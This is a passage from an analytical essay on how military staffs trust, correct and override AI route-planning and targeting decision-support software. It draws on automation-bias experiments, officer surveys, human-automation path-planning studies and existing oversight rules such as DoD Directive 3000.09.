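*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, suggests why the trainees ignored the labels. The researchers had told them that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust what they see for themselves over what a machine reports. Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake.

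They lost little by doing so. The labels were wrong as often as they were right, so a label gave no useful information about what the stranger was holding. The adviser's accuracy in the aircraft experiment was also random. In both experiments, the best strategy for anyone who could see the picture was to ignore the software. These experiments can show whether future officers resist bad advice, but not whether they would make good use of advice that is right 95 times in 100.

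### What officers say they would trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI. The US military draws its future generals and admirals from these colleges' students. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably.

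Nearly a hundred officers took part in Lushenko's study, which he describes in an article for the Modern War Institute. Each read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system used in a war and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions combined features at random, so Lushenko could estimate each feature's average effect on trust. The officers placed more trust in systems that were non-lethal, precise and supervised by humans. They also valued sparing civilians, protecting their own troops, contributing to the mission and complying with international law. One officer wanted any strike system that left no human to hold accountable to be more than 95 per cent precise.

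A month later, nearly 500 cadets from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities, answered a similar survey. They were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly if the systems contributed a lot to the mission. Their answers are compatible with the caution of the cadets at West Point, because a person can tolerate a system that sometimes errs and still refuse to follow it when she sees an error. The first RoboLeader experiment also showed that stated trust is a poor guide to how people use software.

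The officers Lushenko surveyed were a convenience sample, and he does not claim that they represent the US military. If their answers apply to terrain analysis at all, they suggest that officers would trust a route planner more readily than a strike system, because the planner harms nobody directly and a person approves the route.

### Approval in seconds

Accounts of real targeting describe much quicker acceptance. The best-known accounts concern Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, according to Responsible Statecraft's summary of a +972 Magazine investigation. *Black Box Warfare* refers to reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

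Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the reports that operators decided within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

Even if the approvals did take 20 seconds, automation bias is only one possible cause. An operator ordered to approve every target above a certain score is following a rule, and if that score is too low, whoever set it made the mistake. The same could happen with routes. If a standing order requires convoys to take the recommended route unless a bridge is down, the staff will almost never override the software, whatever they think of it.

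Targeting has become faster since then. Georgia Tech (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, thanks in part to AI. That is one every 86 seconds on average, but many teams presumably worked at once, so we can't tell from this figure how long anyone spent on a decision. Even so, the experiments are far from practice, since each cadet judged only ten aircraft in a survey that typically took 12 minutes. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that software may also pass a static test and then behave very differently in a workflow where people have seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs.

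Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues in Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* that academic studies cannot reproduce the extreme fatigue and sustained danger of combat. He also expects commanders to follow software partly to protect themselves from blame, and in an online experiment nobody's career depends on the answer.

Hay also describes NASA experiments in which flight crews tended to follow wrong automated cues from electronic checklists. These crews talked to one another less before deciding than crews with paper checklists did. Planning staffs rely on these conversations to catch mistakes, and studies of people working alone cannot show whether software reduces them.

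The experiments and the reports could both be accurate, because people show more automation bias when software is consistently reliable. Lyell and Coiera also describe this pattern in a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues. The adviser in the aircraft experiment was wrong about half the time, which probably kept the cadets alert.

### From targets to routes

A driver at the edge of a field is in much the same position as the Australian trainees. She can see the ground and will probably trust what she sees over a coloured map. A planner at headquarters cannot see the valley, so she is more like a cadet in the harder aircraft rounds, where one identifying feature was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds from their error rates because nobody could have told from the picture whether the advice was right. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice is therefore weak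 evidence about how a planner would judge a route from the map alone.

Reconnaissance could change that by giving her evidence to check the software against, such as a patrol's report of standing water on the valley floor. The cadets had evidence to check against in the easy rounds. Their results give some reason to hope she would use it, although the busier RoboLeader participants often missed such reports.

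Mistakes about soft ground are also discovered sooner than many targeting mistakes, which over many convoys should help a staff learn how reliable its software is. But the staff may give up on the software after one failure, as the Australian trainees did. If a route planner is wrong 5 times in 100, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one bad route in the first 20, even though the software is performing as expected.

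The harm from that loss of trust depends on how much longer the alternative route takes. With the earlier figures, a staff that always took the ridge would lose 6 minutes on each of the 95 sound recommendations and save 114 minutes on each of the 5 bad ones. Both totals are 570 minutes, so the staff would lose no time on average by ignoring the software. If the ridge took 20 minutes longer than the valley instead of 6, the staff would lose 1,900 minutes and save only 500.

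Like the RoboLeader participants, the cadets and the trainees had no local expertise. A soldier with local expertise would probably override the software more often, and with better reason.

The Israeli result is the hardest to apply to routes. A soldier who distrusts a recommended strike can decline it, but a planner who distrusts a recommended route still has to get the supplies forward and can only choose another route with its own risks. The aversion was also strongest where a strike threatened many civilians, whereas the main danger on most supply routes is to the convoy. Planners might be similarly reluctant to accept a route that would draw fire onto a village.

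Participants in the aircraft and shooting tasks could always see both possible answers. Talbert (2026) warns in *The Triage Trap* that in practice AI can determine which options reach a commander before he has weighed any alternatives. If a planner's screen shows only the valley route, a count of overrides will record her as agreeing with the software even if she never thought of the ridge route.

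## How can a planner correct the analysis instead of only rejecting the route?

Suppose a patrol reports that the river has flooded the last 2 km of the valley and that trucks there can manage about 5 km/h. The planner could reject the valley route and send today's convoy along the ridge, or she could mark the flood on the map and have the software search again. Today's convoy takes the ridge either way, but marking the flood also lets the software account for it tomorrow, when a colleague who hasn't heard about it asks for a route.

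### Marking the flood

Once the planner marks the flood, the first 8 km of the valley take 24 minutes at 20 km/h, and the last 2 km take another 24 minutes at 5 km/h. The valley total rises from 30 minutes to 48, so the search returns the ridge route, which takes 36 minutes.

The calculation also lets her check her reason for rejecting the valley. The ridge is faster whenever the flooded stretch takes more than 12 minutes, which means any speed below 10 km/h, so a rough estimate from the patrol is good enough. If the water covered only the last 500 metres, the valley would take 34.5 minutes and still be faster, which she would not find out if she only rejected the route.

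She may also get a route nobody had considered. Suppose a farm track leaves the valley at the 8 km mark and reaches the forward site after another 3 km, at 20 km/h. That route takes 33 minutes, which is slower than the dry valley, so the software never proposed it. Once the flood is on the map, it becomes the fastest route, three minutes faster than the ridge.

The flood stays on the map for the next convoy. If her colleague's trucks start from another depot but would use the same last 2 km, the software adds the right delay and searches for a way around. If she had only rejected the route, the software would still use a speed of 20 km/h for the flooded stretch, and her colleague would depend on someone telling him about the flood.

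Mistaken edits stay on the map too. If the patrol gave the wrong grid reference and the valley is dry, an override delays one convoy by 6 minutes, while an edit also delays every later convoy by 6 minutes. Even a correct edit becomes wrong when the water drains. If ten convoys a day would otherwise use the valley, they lose a total of an hour a day, and nobody finds out because no truck enters the valley to see that it has dried.

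An expiry date would limit the damage, but a flood can outlast it. If the software then restored the 20 km/h speed without warning, it would route trucks into the water. It would be safer to keep the slow speed until someone has checked the valley and to use the date as a reminder. Storing the flood in NATO's separate file for temporary conditions would also keep it out of the permanent terrain data.

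Which number she edits also matters. The 5 km/h applies to her trucks, and a tank or a light car would move through the same water at a different speed. If she enters the water depth or soil wetness instead, the mobility model can calculate a speed for each vehicle. But patrols are more likely to report how fast their trucks went than how strong the soil was, so she may have to guess which soil value corresponds to 5 km/h.

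### Matching the edit to the reason

Editing the terrain data is only one way to intervene. The table compares it with five others.

| What the planner does | Knowledge it captures | What the software can still check | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the route | Only that she objects | Nothing, until she proposes another route | The next planner gets the same route |
| Chooses among several routes | Which trade-off she prefers | The time, fuel and threat of each route | The best route may not be on the list |
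| Draws a route or moves waypoints | Places to use or avoid, but not why | The cost of her route, and whether it crosses known obstacles | Her route may be much slower than it needs to be |
| Forbids or opens an area | A firm limit, such as a broken bridge | Whether any route remains, and how long the detour is | A mild doubt becomes a total ban, or a safeguard disappears |
| Changes the weights | The commander's priorities | Everything about the terrain | Routes change across the whole map |
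| Edits the terrain data | A fact about the ground | The best route for other trips and vehicles | Errors spread, and true facts go out of date |

Rejecting a route gives the software so little information that even a request for "another route" can fail. On a grid of 100-metre cells, the second-ranked route is probably the same valley route with one cell shifted to the side. Software that offers alternatives therefore needs a rule for how different they must be, and whoever writes that rule partly decides whether the planner sees the ridge route.

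The wrong kind of edit can produce the right route now and a bad one when conditions change. If the planner closes the flooded stretch instead of lowering its speed, and a landslide then lengthens the ridge trip to 90 minutes, the software will still send the trucks along the ridge, although they could get through the water in 48 minutes. A collapsed bridge needs to be closed, because if she enters it as slow ground, the software will route trucks across it whenever the detour is long enough. Opening an area that the software marks no-go is riskier than closing one, and she also has to supply a speed for it, since the model has none.

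A planner can adjust the weights until the software recommends the route she wants, but this leaves the flood out of the analysis. In the earlier example, counting each point of threat as three minutes instead of one was enough to make the software choose the ridge, and she could do the same here. But the change would also send every other convoy on the map on longer detours to avoid danger. And if the enemy left the area and both threat ratings fell to zero, the software would recommend the valley again, still assuming that a convoy could drive through the flood at 20 km/h.

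### Seeing how the routes differ

Choosing among several routes is the easiest of these interventions, provided the planner can see the tradeoffs between them. Perelman and colleagues tested a US Army prototype for robotic combat vehicles that had two tools for this purpose. The Transparent Route Planner draws the complete route on the map, and the Comparator Display charts how each route scores on each criterion.

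The prototype stored its three layers of obstacles and threats as grids of 3-metre cells, covering an area about 2.9 km square. A crew member chose the criteria, the software added up the matching layers, and a variant of A* found the route with the lowest total. She could plan one route to save fuel and another to avoid roadside bombs, then compare both on every criterion. In the 2020 version, she had to enter the criteria through a script and could not yet weight them, though the designers planned to add this.

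They also expected that a working version could build its threat layers partly from objects that soldiers place on the shared map. A soldier who reported a bomb would then correct the analysis for everyone, with the same benefits and risks as marking the flood.

The way the chart scales its scores can itself influence the choice. For each criterion, a route with cost x gets

score = (2 − x/m) + |lowest value of (2 − x/m) among the routes|

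where m is the lowest cost among the routes. For time, the dry valley (30 minutes) scores 1.8 and the ridge (36 minutes) scores 1.6. For threat, with the earlier ratings of 5 and 2, the valley scores 0 and the ridge 1.5. The gap in threat looks more than seven times as large as the gap in time because the chart compares ratios, and the valley's threat is two and a half times the ridge's. A commander who would accept three more points of threat to save six minutes should still choose the valley, however bad it looks on the chart.

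In the drawing test described earlier, the ten civilian employees' average error was 1,195 cells with the Transparent Route Planner and 6,866 with the standard display. Perelman and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller figure measures only drawing errors, because participants had just seen the full route. The larger figure is more informative because it measures how badly people guess a route that the display doesn't show.

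Nine of the ten participants were better at inferring a route's criteria with the Comparator Display, but the average gain of 15.9 per cent was below the project's goal of at least 25 per cent. Practice may account for some of the gain, since everyone did 44 trials without the chart and then the same 44 with it. Participants saw one route at a time and couldn't change anything, so the test doesn't show whether the chart helps a planner choose between a valley route and a ridge route.

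### Drawing the route by hand

A planner may prefer to draw the route herself, and two experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology show how well people do this. *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration* (Marquez and Cummings, 2008) describes the first, and Márquez's doctoral thesis, *Human-Automation Collaboration* (2007), describes both. The participants, mostly graduate students, used a map of the Moon near the Apollo 14 landing site to plan walks for astronauts. They had to avoid steep ground, pass through a designated area and keep the total cost as low as possible.

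In the first experiment, 27 people planned some routes by placing every waypoint, and the software joined the points with straight lines and scored the route. For other routes, they placed a single waypoint in the designated area, and the software found the best-scoring path through it. The scores depended on the angle of the sunlight, which affects how well an astronaut can see the ground.

When people placed all the waypoints, their routes cost 5 per cent more than the best possible route under the simpler cost formula and 16 per cent more under the harder one. When the software filled in the path, the excess was about 0.25 per cent under both. People also finished faster with the software, averaging 162 seconds instead of 242, but they always used it in the later trials, after more practice.

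The drawback of the software's help was that participants understood less about the route and its cost. After each trial, they answered questions such as where the sun had been, or how the cost would change if it moved. They averaged 3.2 correct answers out of 4 when they had placed the waypoints themselves and 2.3 when the software had filled in the path. Marquez and Cummings attribute the difference to how people worked. Those placing waypoints by hand spent 40 to 50 per cent of their time adjusting them and watching the cost change, while those with the software's help mostly discarded routes and made new ones. A planner who moves a waypoint off the valley floor and sees the travel time rise sharply learns how much that slope slows movement, which she may need to know when the route fails.

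The second experiment suggests that routes drawn by hand for speed may be far from the fastest. Another 34 people placed all their own waypoints and tried to minimise distance, travel time, energy use, or a combination of energy and sunlight. Their routes exceeded the possible minimum by 3 per cent for distance, 7 per cent for energy and 6 per cent for the combination, but by 60 per cent for time. Márquez had expected the combination to be hardest. She explains that walking speed depended so strongly on slope that moving a waypoint slightly could change the travel time a great deal. Many participants also said they looked for the shortest path, which ignores slope.

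The planner's own software minimises travel time, and a truck's speed also depends on slope. If she drew a valley route as inefficiently as these participants did, a 30-minute trip could take 48 minutes, a delay as long as the one the flood causes. A hand-drawn route is therefore safest where the ground allows few alternatives, as on a ridge road. Across open country, she would do better to place a few waypoints at places she knows something about and let the software find the way between them. Márquez suggests this mixed method for future research, and the via points in the Norwegian planning tool SWAP already work similarly.

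In both experiments, about three-quarters of the people who placed waypoints by hand preferred to adjust an existing route, and the rest drew whole new ones. Neither method produced better routes overall. Among those who adjusted, people who spent more of their time adjusting tended to do better, but the correlation was weak (−0.19). Under time pressure, people who drew whole routes took 1.4 minutes on average, and those who adjusted took about twice as long.

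Márquez also compared three displays: a contour map, a map coloured by the lowest total cost of reaching the goal from each point, and the two combined. No display consistently led to lower-cost routes. The coloured map helped people start closer to their final answer when the cost combined energy and sunlight, which few people can estimate by eye. She recommends giving planners access to both the raw terrain and the total cost, but not overlaying them.

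Tools for drawing routes can also be worse than having no tool. Marquez and Cummings review a study by Chen and Pritchett in which pilots had to reroute an aircraft in an emergency. The pilots did worst with a computer aid that left them to build the route themselves. They did best when they adopted a route already loaded into the aid, though not significantly better than with paper charts alone.

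In one comparison of drone routing, people working interactively with an optimisation program produced routes that covered significantly more high-priority targets than the fully automated solution did, with no significant loss in the total number of targets covered and no significant change in how many lay in threat zones. Perhaps the people gave important targets more weight than the automated solution did. If so, changing the program's weights might have achieved the same result without anyone editing the routes.

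### Knowing the model is wrong

In the last part of the second experiment, Márquez told participants that the software's cost formulas were wrong. She showed them graphs of expected and actual costs on different slopes, so they knew roughly what the errors were. They still had to plan with the faulty formulas because the program gave them no way to enter what they had learned. A planner who has heard about the flood but can't mark it on the map has the same problem.

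The average excess over the best route fell from 60 per cent to 53 per cent for travel time, but rose from 6 per cent to 10 per cent for energy and sunlight combined. The improvement in travel time came mainly from people who had only the coloured cost map, even though its colours came from the wrong formulas. Márquez had expected them to do worst. Some of them said they had turned to a still-accurate chart of the elevation along their route. However, everyone did these trials last, on rotated versions of problems they had already solved, so practice could explain the improvement.

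*Human-automated path planning optimization and decision support* (2012), which appears to cover the same experiment, concludes that people who know automation is imperfect can adjust effectively. The thesis supports this conclusion only for travel time, if at all.

The clearest difficulty was knowing when to stop editing. When the cost figures on the screen were unreliable, people often drew a good route, kept editing and submitted a worse one. For travel time, the submitted route was on average 5 per cent worse than the best one they had drawn, and 28 per cent worse in the worst case. Despite the warning, they spent no longer on the task than before.

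Márquez recommends that planning tools let people add or remove obstacles and change the cost formulas, as well as move waypoints. That would have let her participants correct the error once and then rely on the figures again. She notes that she didn't test this directly, and neither did the Army's tests of its route planner. The case for correcting the terrain data therefore rests mostly on the logic of the valley example and on field evidence such as the spare parts retailer whose profits rose when merchants could adjust the forecasts behind its inventory algorithm.

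### Teaching software from a few examples

A planner can mark one flood in a minute, but a district has too many soft fields to mark individually. Several newer systems for driverless and remotely driven vehicles apply a small number of human judgements to all similar ground.

The method closest to a planner's needs is one that Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025), in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning*, designed. One of them works at the Army Research Laboratory. A user clicks on two patches of ground in an image, says which is preferable, and gives the strength of that preference as a number α between 0 and 1. The method relates α to the costs of the two patches, H₁ for the preferred one and H₂ for the other, through a standard formula for paired comparisons:

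(α + 1) / 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(H₂ − H₁))

A preference of 0 gives equal costs, a preference of 0.5 gives a cost gap of 1.1, and a preference of 0.9 gives a gap of 2.9. A neural network trained on many such examples produces a cost map for the whole image, and it needs no retraining when the user changes her mind.

Mao and colleagues tested the method by planning routes on aerial maps of seven environments. In five, its routes had the lowest extra cost compared with the best route on the true cost map. They also compared its cost maps with labelled off-road photographs, and it did better than every rival except a system trained on photographs from the same collection. These tests measured whether the map reflected preferences that the researchers had set, and involved no military planners. The costs have no unit, so a planner can't use a map that rates grass as worse than gravel to work out whether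 the valley takes 30 minutes or 48.

*Do You Know the Way?* (Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) describes a robot that stops when its camera records a scene unlike any it has stored. It then prompts a person to say which of two marked points would be easier to cross, or whether they are equal. Each answer takes about 1.5 seconds, and the system retrains in about a tenth of a second. Prompting the planner addresses a weakness of ordinary corrections, which depend on the planner noticing the problem.

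In simulated forests, warehouses and car parks, the robot reached its goal in 90 to 100 per cent of runs when it prompted often and in 70 to 90 per cent when it prompted less. A rival system succeeded in 10 to 40 per cent of runs when it learned only from its own driving, but did about as well as the prompted robot after five minutes of human driving. Frequent prompting added about a minute to trips of around 50 metres. At that rate, the valley's 10 km would take more than three hours of answering prompts, although the prompts should become rarer as the scenery repeats. Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell also checked a related model's predictions on real photographs, but all the driving was simulated.

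Other systems learn from a person's driving. Nagariya, Filev and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Autonomy*, trained a planner on about five minutes of a person steering a simulated vehicle around patches of mud, rock, water and impassable ground. The planner then made the intended choice in seven new arrangements, including combinations absent from its training. But the simulator labelled the terrain, and the researchers had decided beforehand that mud was better than rock, while a truck driver in March might prefer rock.

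Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH*, describe a system that adjusts its advice to the person driving. It learns several possible cost maps and speed maps from operators steering a vehicle remotely. A questionnaire then places each operator on a scale from aggressive to cautious. For cautious operators, the system gives more weight to the higher-cost maps and recommends lower speeds. In tests with 15 operators and 225 drives, its recommended paths stayed within about 0.2 metres of the operators' own on the measure the researchers used. The operators rated their workload at 22 with the recommendations and 35 without them.

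Agreement between the system's routes and its users' choices shows that the system imitates them well, which is useful only if they choose good routes. Military planning also raises the question of whose attitude to risk the software should follow. If it adjusts to a nervous planner by routing her convoys along the ridge, it replaces her commander's attitude to risk with hers, and she may not realise it.

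*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) describes a system that needs no such input from its user. It learns costs from map data and 1,130 km of recorded vehicle tracks. Its developers tested it on a driverless vehicle at two sites, where its routes were within 5.5 per cent of the length of human ones. Tracks record where people drove but not why they avoided other places. If every driver stayed out of the valley during a month of flooding, a system trained on that month's tracks could learn that similar valleys are bad ground.

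A learned preference changes much more of the map than an ordinary edit. Marking the flood changes about 20 cells on a 100-metre grid, while telling the software that grass is better than gravel changes every grassy cell it can recognise. That saves a lot of work when the judgement is right and the ground really is alike. However, Mao and colleagues' method uses only colour images, and two fields can look the same from above even if one lies on peat. The Lithuanian bog looked harmless from the ground, and a planner who had taught the software to prefer that kind of surface would have made the bog look like a better route.

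## Who should be allowed to override, and under what rules?

A unit has to decide whether a planner may mark a flood on the map without approval from anyone else, since doing so could reroute every later convoy. It also has to decide when a driver may turn back at the water's edge and when a commander may send tanks across ground marked no-go. A single permission to override the software would treat all three alike, although they know different things and put different people at risk.

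### Who may change what

A recommended route becomes an order only when the convoy leader or commander adopts it. A driver who then refuses the route is disobeying that person, which armies treat far more seriously than ignoring a recommendation. The rules therefore have to cover both who may reject a route before anyone issues it and who may leave it afterwards.

Authority to override can be divided by what each person knows. The driver can judge whether her truck will get across the next hundred metres. The convoy leader knows where the other trucks are, so he chooses between roads. The terrain analyst can compare a patrol's report with other evidence, so he edits the soil and water data. The commander decides the priorities, so he sets their weights in the analysis, but his rank doesn't give him knowledge of the soil. He can accept the risk that his tanks will bog down in a marsh, but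 if he has the analyst re-mark the marsh as "go", the next unit will take it for firm ground.

Requiring a second person to agree helps only if that person has information of their own. If the planner misses one bad route in five and a colleague, checking independently, also misses one in five, together they miss one in 25. But if both rely on the same old soil map, they will tend to miss the same routes, and the second check will add delay while catching few more bad routes.

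A useful record includes the recommended route, the age of the data, the decision, the reason for it, and what the ground turned out to be like. It also has to cover the routes people accepted. In the earlier example of 100 convoys, a log of overrides alone would contain the planner's 20 needless detours but not the one bad route she accepted.

Telling people about an override is usually quicker than asking for permission. If the trucks leave the valley for the ridge, the recovery crew needs to know, and so does any unit that might mistake an unexpected convoy for the enemy. A short radio message can inform them without holding up the trucks.

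Warnings and permissions should expire under different rules. A flood warning should stay on the map until someone has checked the water. Permission to cross no-go ground should expire automatically after one crossing or a few hours, because rain or the first vehicles to cross may make the ground worse.

### Four kinds of rule

A unit can choose among four basic rules, and it can use different ones for different decisions.

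| Rule | Gain | Cost when time is short | Behaviour it may encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | The person with the newest facts acts at once | Almost none | Detours out of habit, with nothing learned for the next convoy |
| Override with a stated reason | Others can check the reason and correct the map | Seconds, or a minute if there is a form | Stock reasons, or following the software because that needs no reason |
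| Override with approval | A second person may catch a mistake | The wait, which has no end if the radio fails | Approval without checking, or following the software to avoid asking |
| Fixed limit that nobody on the spot can lift | Pressure from a superior or a deadline can't move it | No way out if the limit is wrong | False entries to get round it |

Requiring approval for overrides can delay convoys more than the mistakes it prevents. The planner's needless detours lost 120 minutes in all. If each of her 24 overrides had needed an approval that held up a convoy for 10 minutes, the convoys would have waited 240 minutes. Even an approver who never made a mistake would have left them two hours worse off, and wrongly refusing a single good override would have added another 114 minutes. Approval saves time here only if it takes less than 5 minutes per request, or if the staff can settle the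 question before the trucks are ready to leave.

Requiring a reason for each override is much less of a burden, but it can make people defer to the software. If a driver has to justify turning back but not going on, following the recommendation protects her from blame, as it seems to have protected the bail judges described earlier. A unit could also require a reason for following the software, at least on routes where a mistake could kill someone. That would take more time, and on routine trips people would probably soon just type "as recommended".

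Fixed limits suit facts that leave little room for judgement, such as the load a bridge can carry, but they still depend on someone having entered the fact correctly. A planner who knows that engineers strengthened a bridge last week, but can't change its rating, may enter her tanks as trucks to get the route she wants. The software will then use the wrong weight, speed and fuel use for the rest of the trip. A duty engineer who can quickly check the bridge and change its rating would remove much of the temptation to mislabel vehicles.

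### A driver refuses a ford

Suppose the software recommends a route through a ford, and the convoy leader adopts it for twenty trucks. The lead driver finds the water above the safe-depth marker. The bridge upstream would add 25 minutes, while a truck stuck in the ford would delay everyone by about 250 minutes. By the earlier threshold, she should refuse to cross if she thinks the chance of getting stuck is above 10 per cent. The threshold is lower if she also counts the danger to her crew.

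A soldier at a river crossing has just seen the water, while the software may be using yesterday's river level. She also has to decide within seconds. Both facts favour letting her stop without approval, much as anyone who sees a danger on a US Army firing range may call a cease-fire.

The driver's right to stop shouldn't include a right to choose a new road for the convoy. If she heads for the bridge on her own, some of the trucks behind may follow her while others wait. She should stop, radio the convoy leader and let him choose. Twenty trucks stopped on a riverbank are an easy target, so the leader should agree on a fallback with his drivers before they set out. For example, if he hasn't answered within two minutes, they take the bridge.

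The leader may have good grounds to disagree with the driver, for example if an identical truck crossed safely five minutes ago. He could then order her across, provided the water is no deeper than the truck's rated fording depth. The unit could make that depth a fixed limit, so that the driver doesn't have to argue with her superior while the convoy waits. She can record her reason for objecting after the crossing or the detour, and the analyst can use it to update the map.

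### A commander sends tanks across no-go ground

Suppose a commander wants to take tanks across a meadow marked no-go. Crossing it would take 30 minutes instead of 90 by the road around it, but recovering a bogged tank would take 12 hours. Crossing saves time on average only if the chance of bogging is below about 8 per cent (60 ÷ 720).

Suppose commanders are right about such ground eight times in ten. Over ten crossings, the eight good ones save 480 minutes and the two bad ones lose 1,320. A 10-minute consultation before each crossing adds 100 minutes in total, but saves 660 if it stops just one of the bad crossings. The wait is therefore worthwhile here, although it was too long to justify for the planner's cautious detours.

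The commander would naturally consult the terrain analyst or an engineer, who can find out why the software marked the meadow no-go. If the cause is an old soil reading, a reconnaissance unit can test the ground, but if it is a minefield, the rules might reserve the decision for a higher headquarters. In either case, the analyst's job is to record any objection before the commander decides. The analyst should not have a veto, because choosing between dangers is the commander's responsibility.

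If the enemy is shelling the road, ten minutes of consultation may do more harm than a bogged tank, so the commander should be able to cross at once and report afterwards. His permission should cover only these tanks on this crossing. Even if all of them get through, the meadow should stay no-go until someone inspects it.

The rules for the ford are looser mainly because a wrong refusal usually loses minutes, while a wrong crossing can lose a vehicle and its crew. The commander may also be well behind the lead tank, whereas the driver would be in the water herself. But if the ford is the only way to reach a surrounded unit, turning back could lead to more deaths than trying to cross, so the convoy leader needs the authority to tell the driver to try.

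### What the existing rules require

The best-known US rule on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't cover a route planner for supply trucks. It could cover an armed driverless vehicle that used the same planner, but its central requirement would still concern the use of force, and the choice of where to ford a river would matter only indirectly.

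Some of the directive's requirements would nevertheless suit route software. It requires interfaces to make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, and to give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires a weapon to stop or get further input if it cannot complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the operator's intentions. A similar rule could let software reroute a convoy only inside a certain corridor and before a certain hour.

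Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, again before use in the field, and again if their algorithms or intended environment change substantially. Few armies would review route software at that level, but a staff could reasonably recheck a planner before using it on peat if its developers tested it on desert sand.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness allows for different weapons and situations, but a soldier can't tell from it whether she may refuse. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly thought the original 2012 version banned autonomous weapons. A driver could just as easily misread a rule and think she has to follow the route on her screen.

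The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The requirements described here come from the 2023 version, which was still on the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, in mid-August. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software-driven process of finding and striking targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring some decision-support software under the directive, though probably not software that plans supply routes.

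Congress may also add rules. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports of incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill does not specify what human judgment would involve either.

The US Department of Defense's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, cover more than weapons. Personnel remain responsible for how they use AI, relevant staff must understand how it works, and the department must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles probably apply to route-planning software, since a US definition of AI quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) includes machines that make recommendations toward objectives people have set. However, switching software off is much cruder than correcting it.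 A staff could be able to switch off a route planner and still have no rule about who may correct it, for example by marking a flood.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, explicitly includes decision-support systems. It calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it lets each state decide who may override which systems.

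NATO's 2021 principles call for clear human responsibility, traceable decisions and the ability to disengage a system. Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. For military AI more generally, it calls for clear human responsibility and defined means of human control. None of these principles covers whether a driver may refuse a convoy leader's order.

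Unit procedures would have to fill that gap. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, has published an article on AI targeting that offers five draft procedures for units, because formal doctrine does not yet include them. Those drafts concern targeting, so a transport unit would need its own.

Some civilian law is more specific. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it is useful here only as a comparison. It shows that a law can require a second check for only the most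 serious decisions and let one person reject other outputs.

Writing principles down doesn't ensure that people follow them. Officials told a congressional watchdog that the Pentagon's AI projects don't always adhere closely to its own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### Training, gates and shrinking authority

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has recommended user training, certification, and responsible-AI officers for military decision-support software. Training could include routes that instructors know to be bad, so that planners practise rejecting them. Certification could permit a staff to use the software only for particular vehicles and terrain, and lapse when either changes. A responsible-AI officer could keep the record of overrides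 and make sure someone checks the reasons given for them, such as whether a valley really was flooded.

Such an officer needs time and staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026. If units gave the job to a planner who already had another job, record-keeping would probably be among the first tasks neglected in a crisis.

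*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for the Brazilian armed forces in which, at the operational level, the commander must approve a recommendation before it takes effect. An AI agent would consult maps, weather forecasts and reports of dangerous areas, then suggest several routes with the advantages and risks of each. Every recommendation would have to be traceable to its data, and the system would log who gave each instruction.

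Under this gate, unlike the approval rule discussed earlier, a commander must approve a decision to follow the software. If he does nothing, the trucks stay where they are. That protects against a bad order going out unnoticed, but under pressure he may approve everything to keep the trucks moving.

Braga and colleagues have not built a prototype, but they propose to test one partly by how often people override it and how long approvals take. They list both measures under the cost of human oversight. That label is risky because if headquarters treats overrides as a cost, staffs can improve their figures by accepting more bad routes. The measures would be more useful for finding approvals given without thought. For example, if a route takes a minute to read and officers approve it in four seconds, the approval step is adding little.

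Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled an arrangement in which the software's authority grows and shrinks with conditions. In their simulation, it changes at the rate

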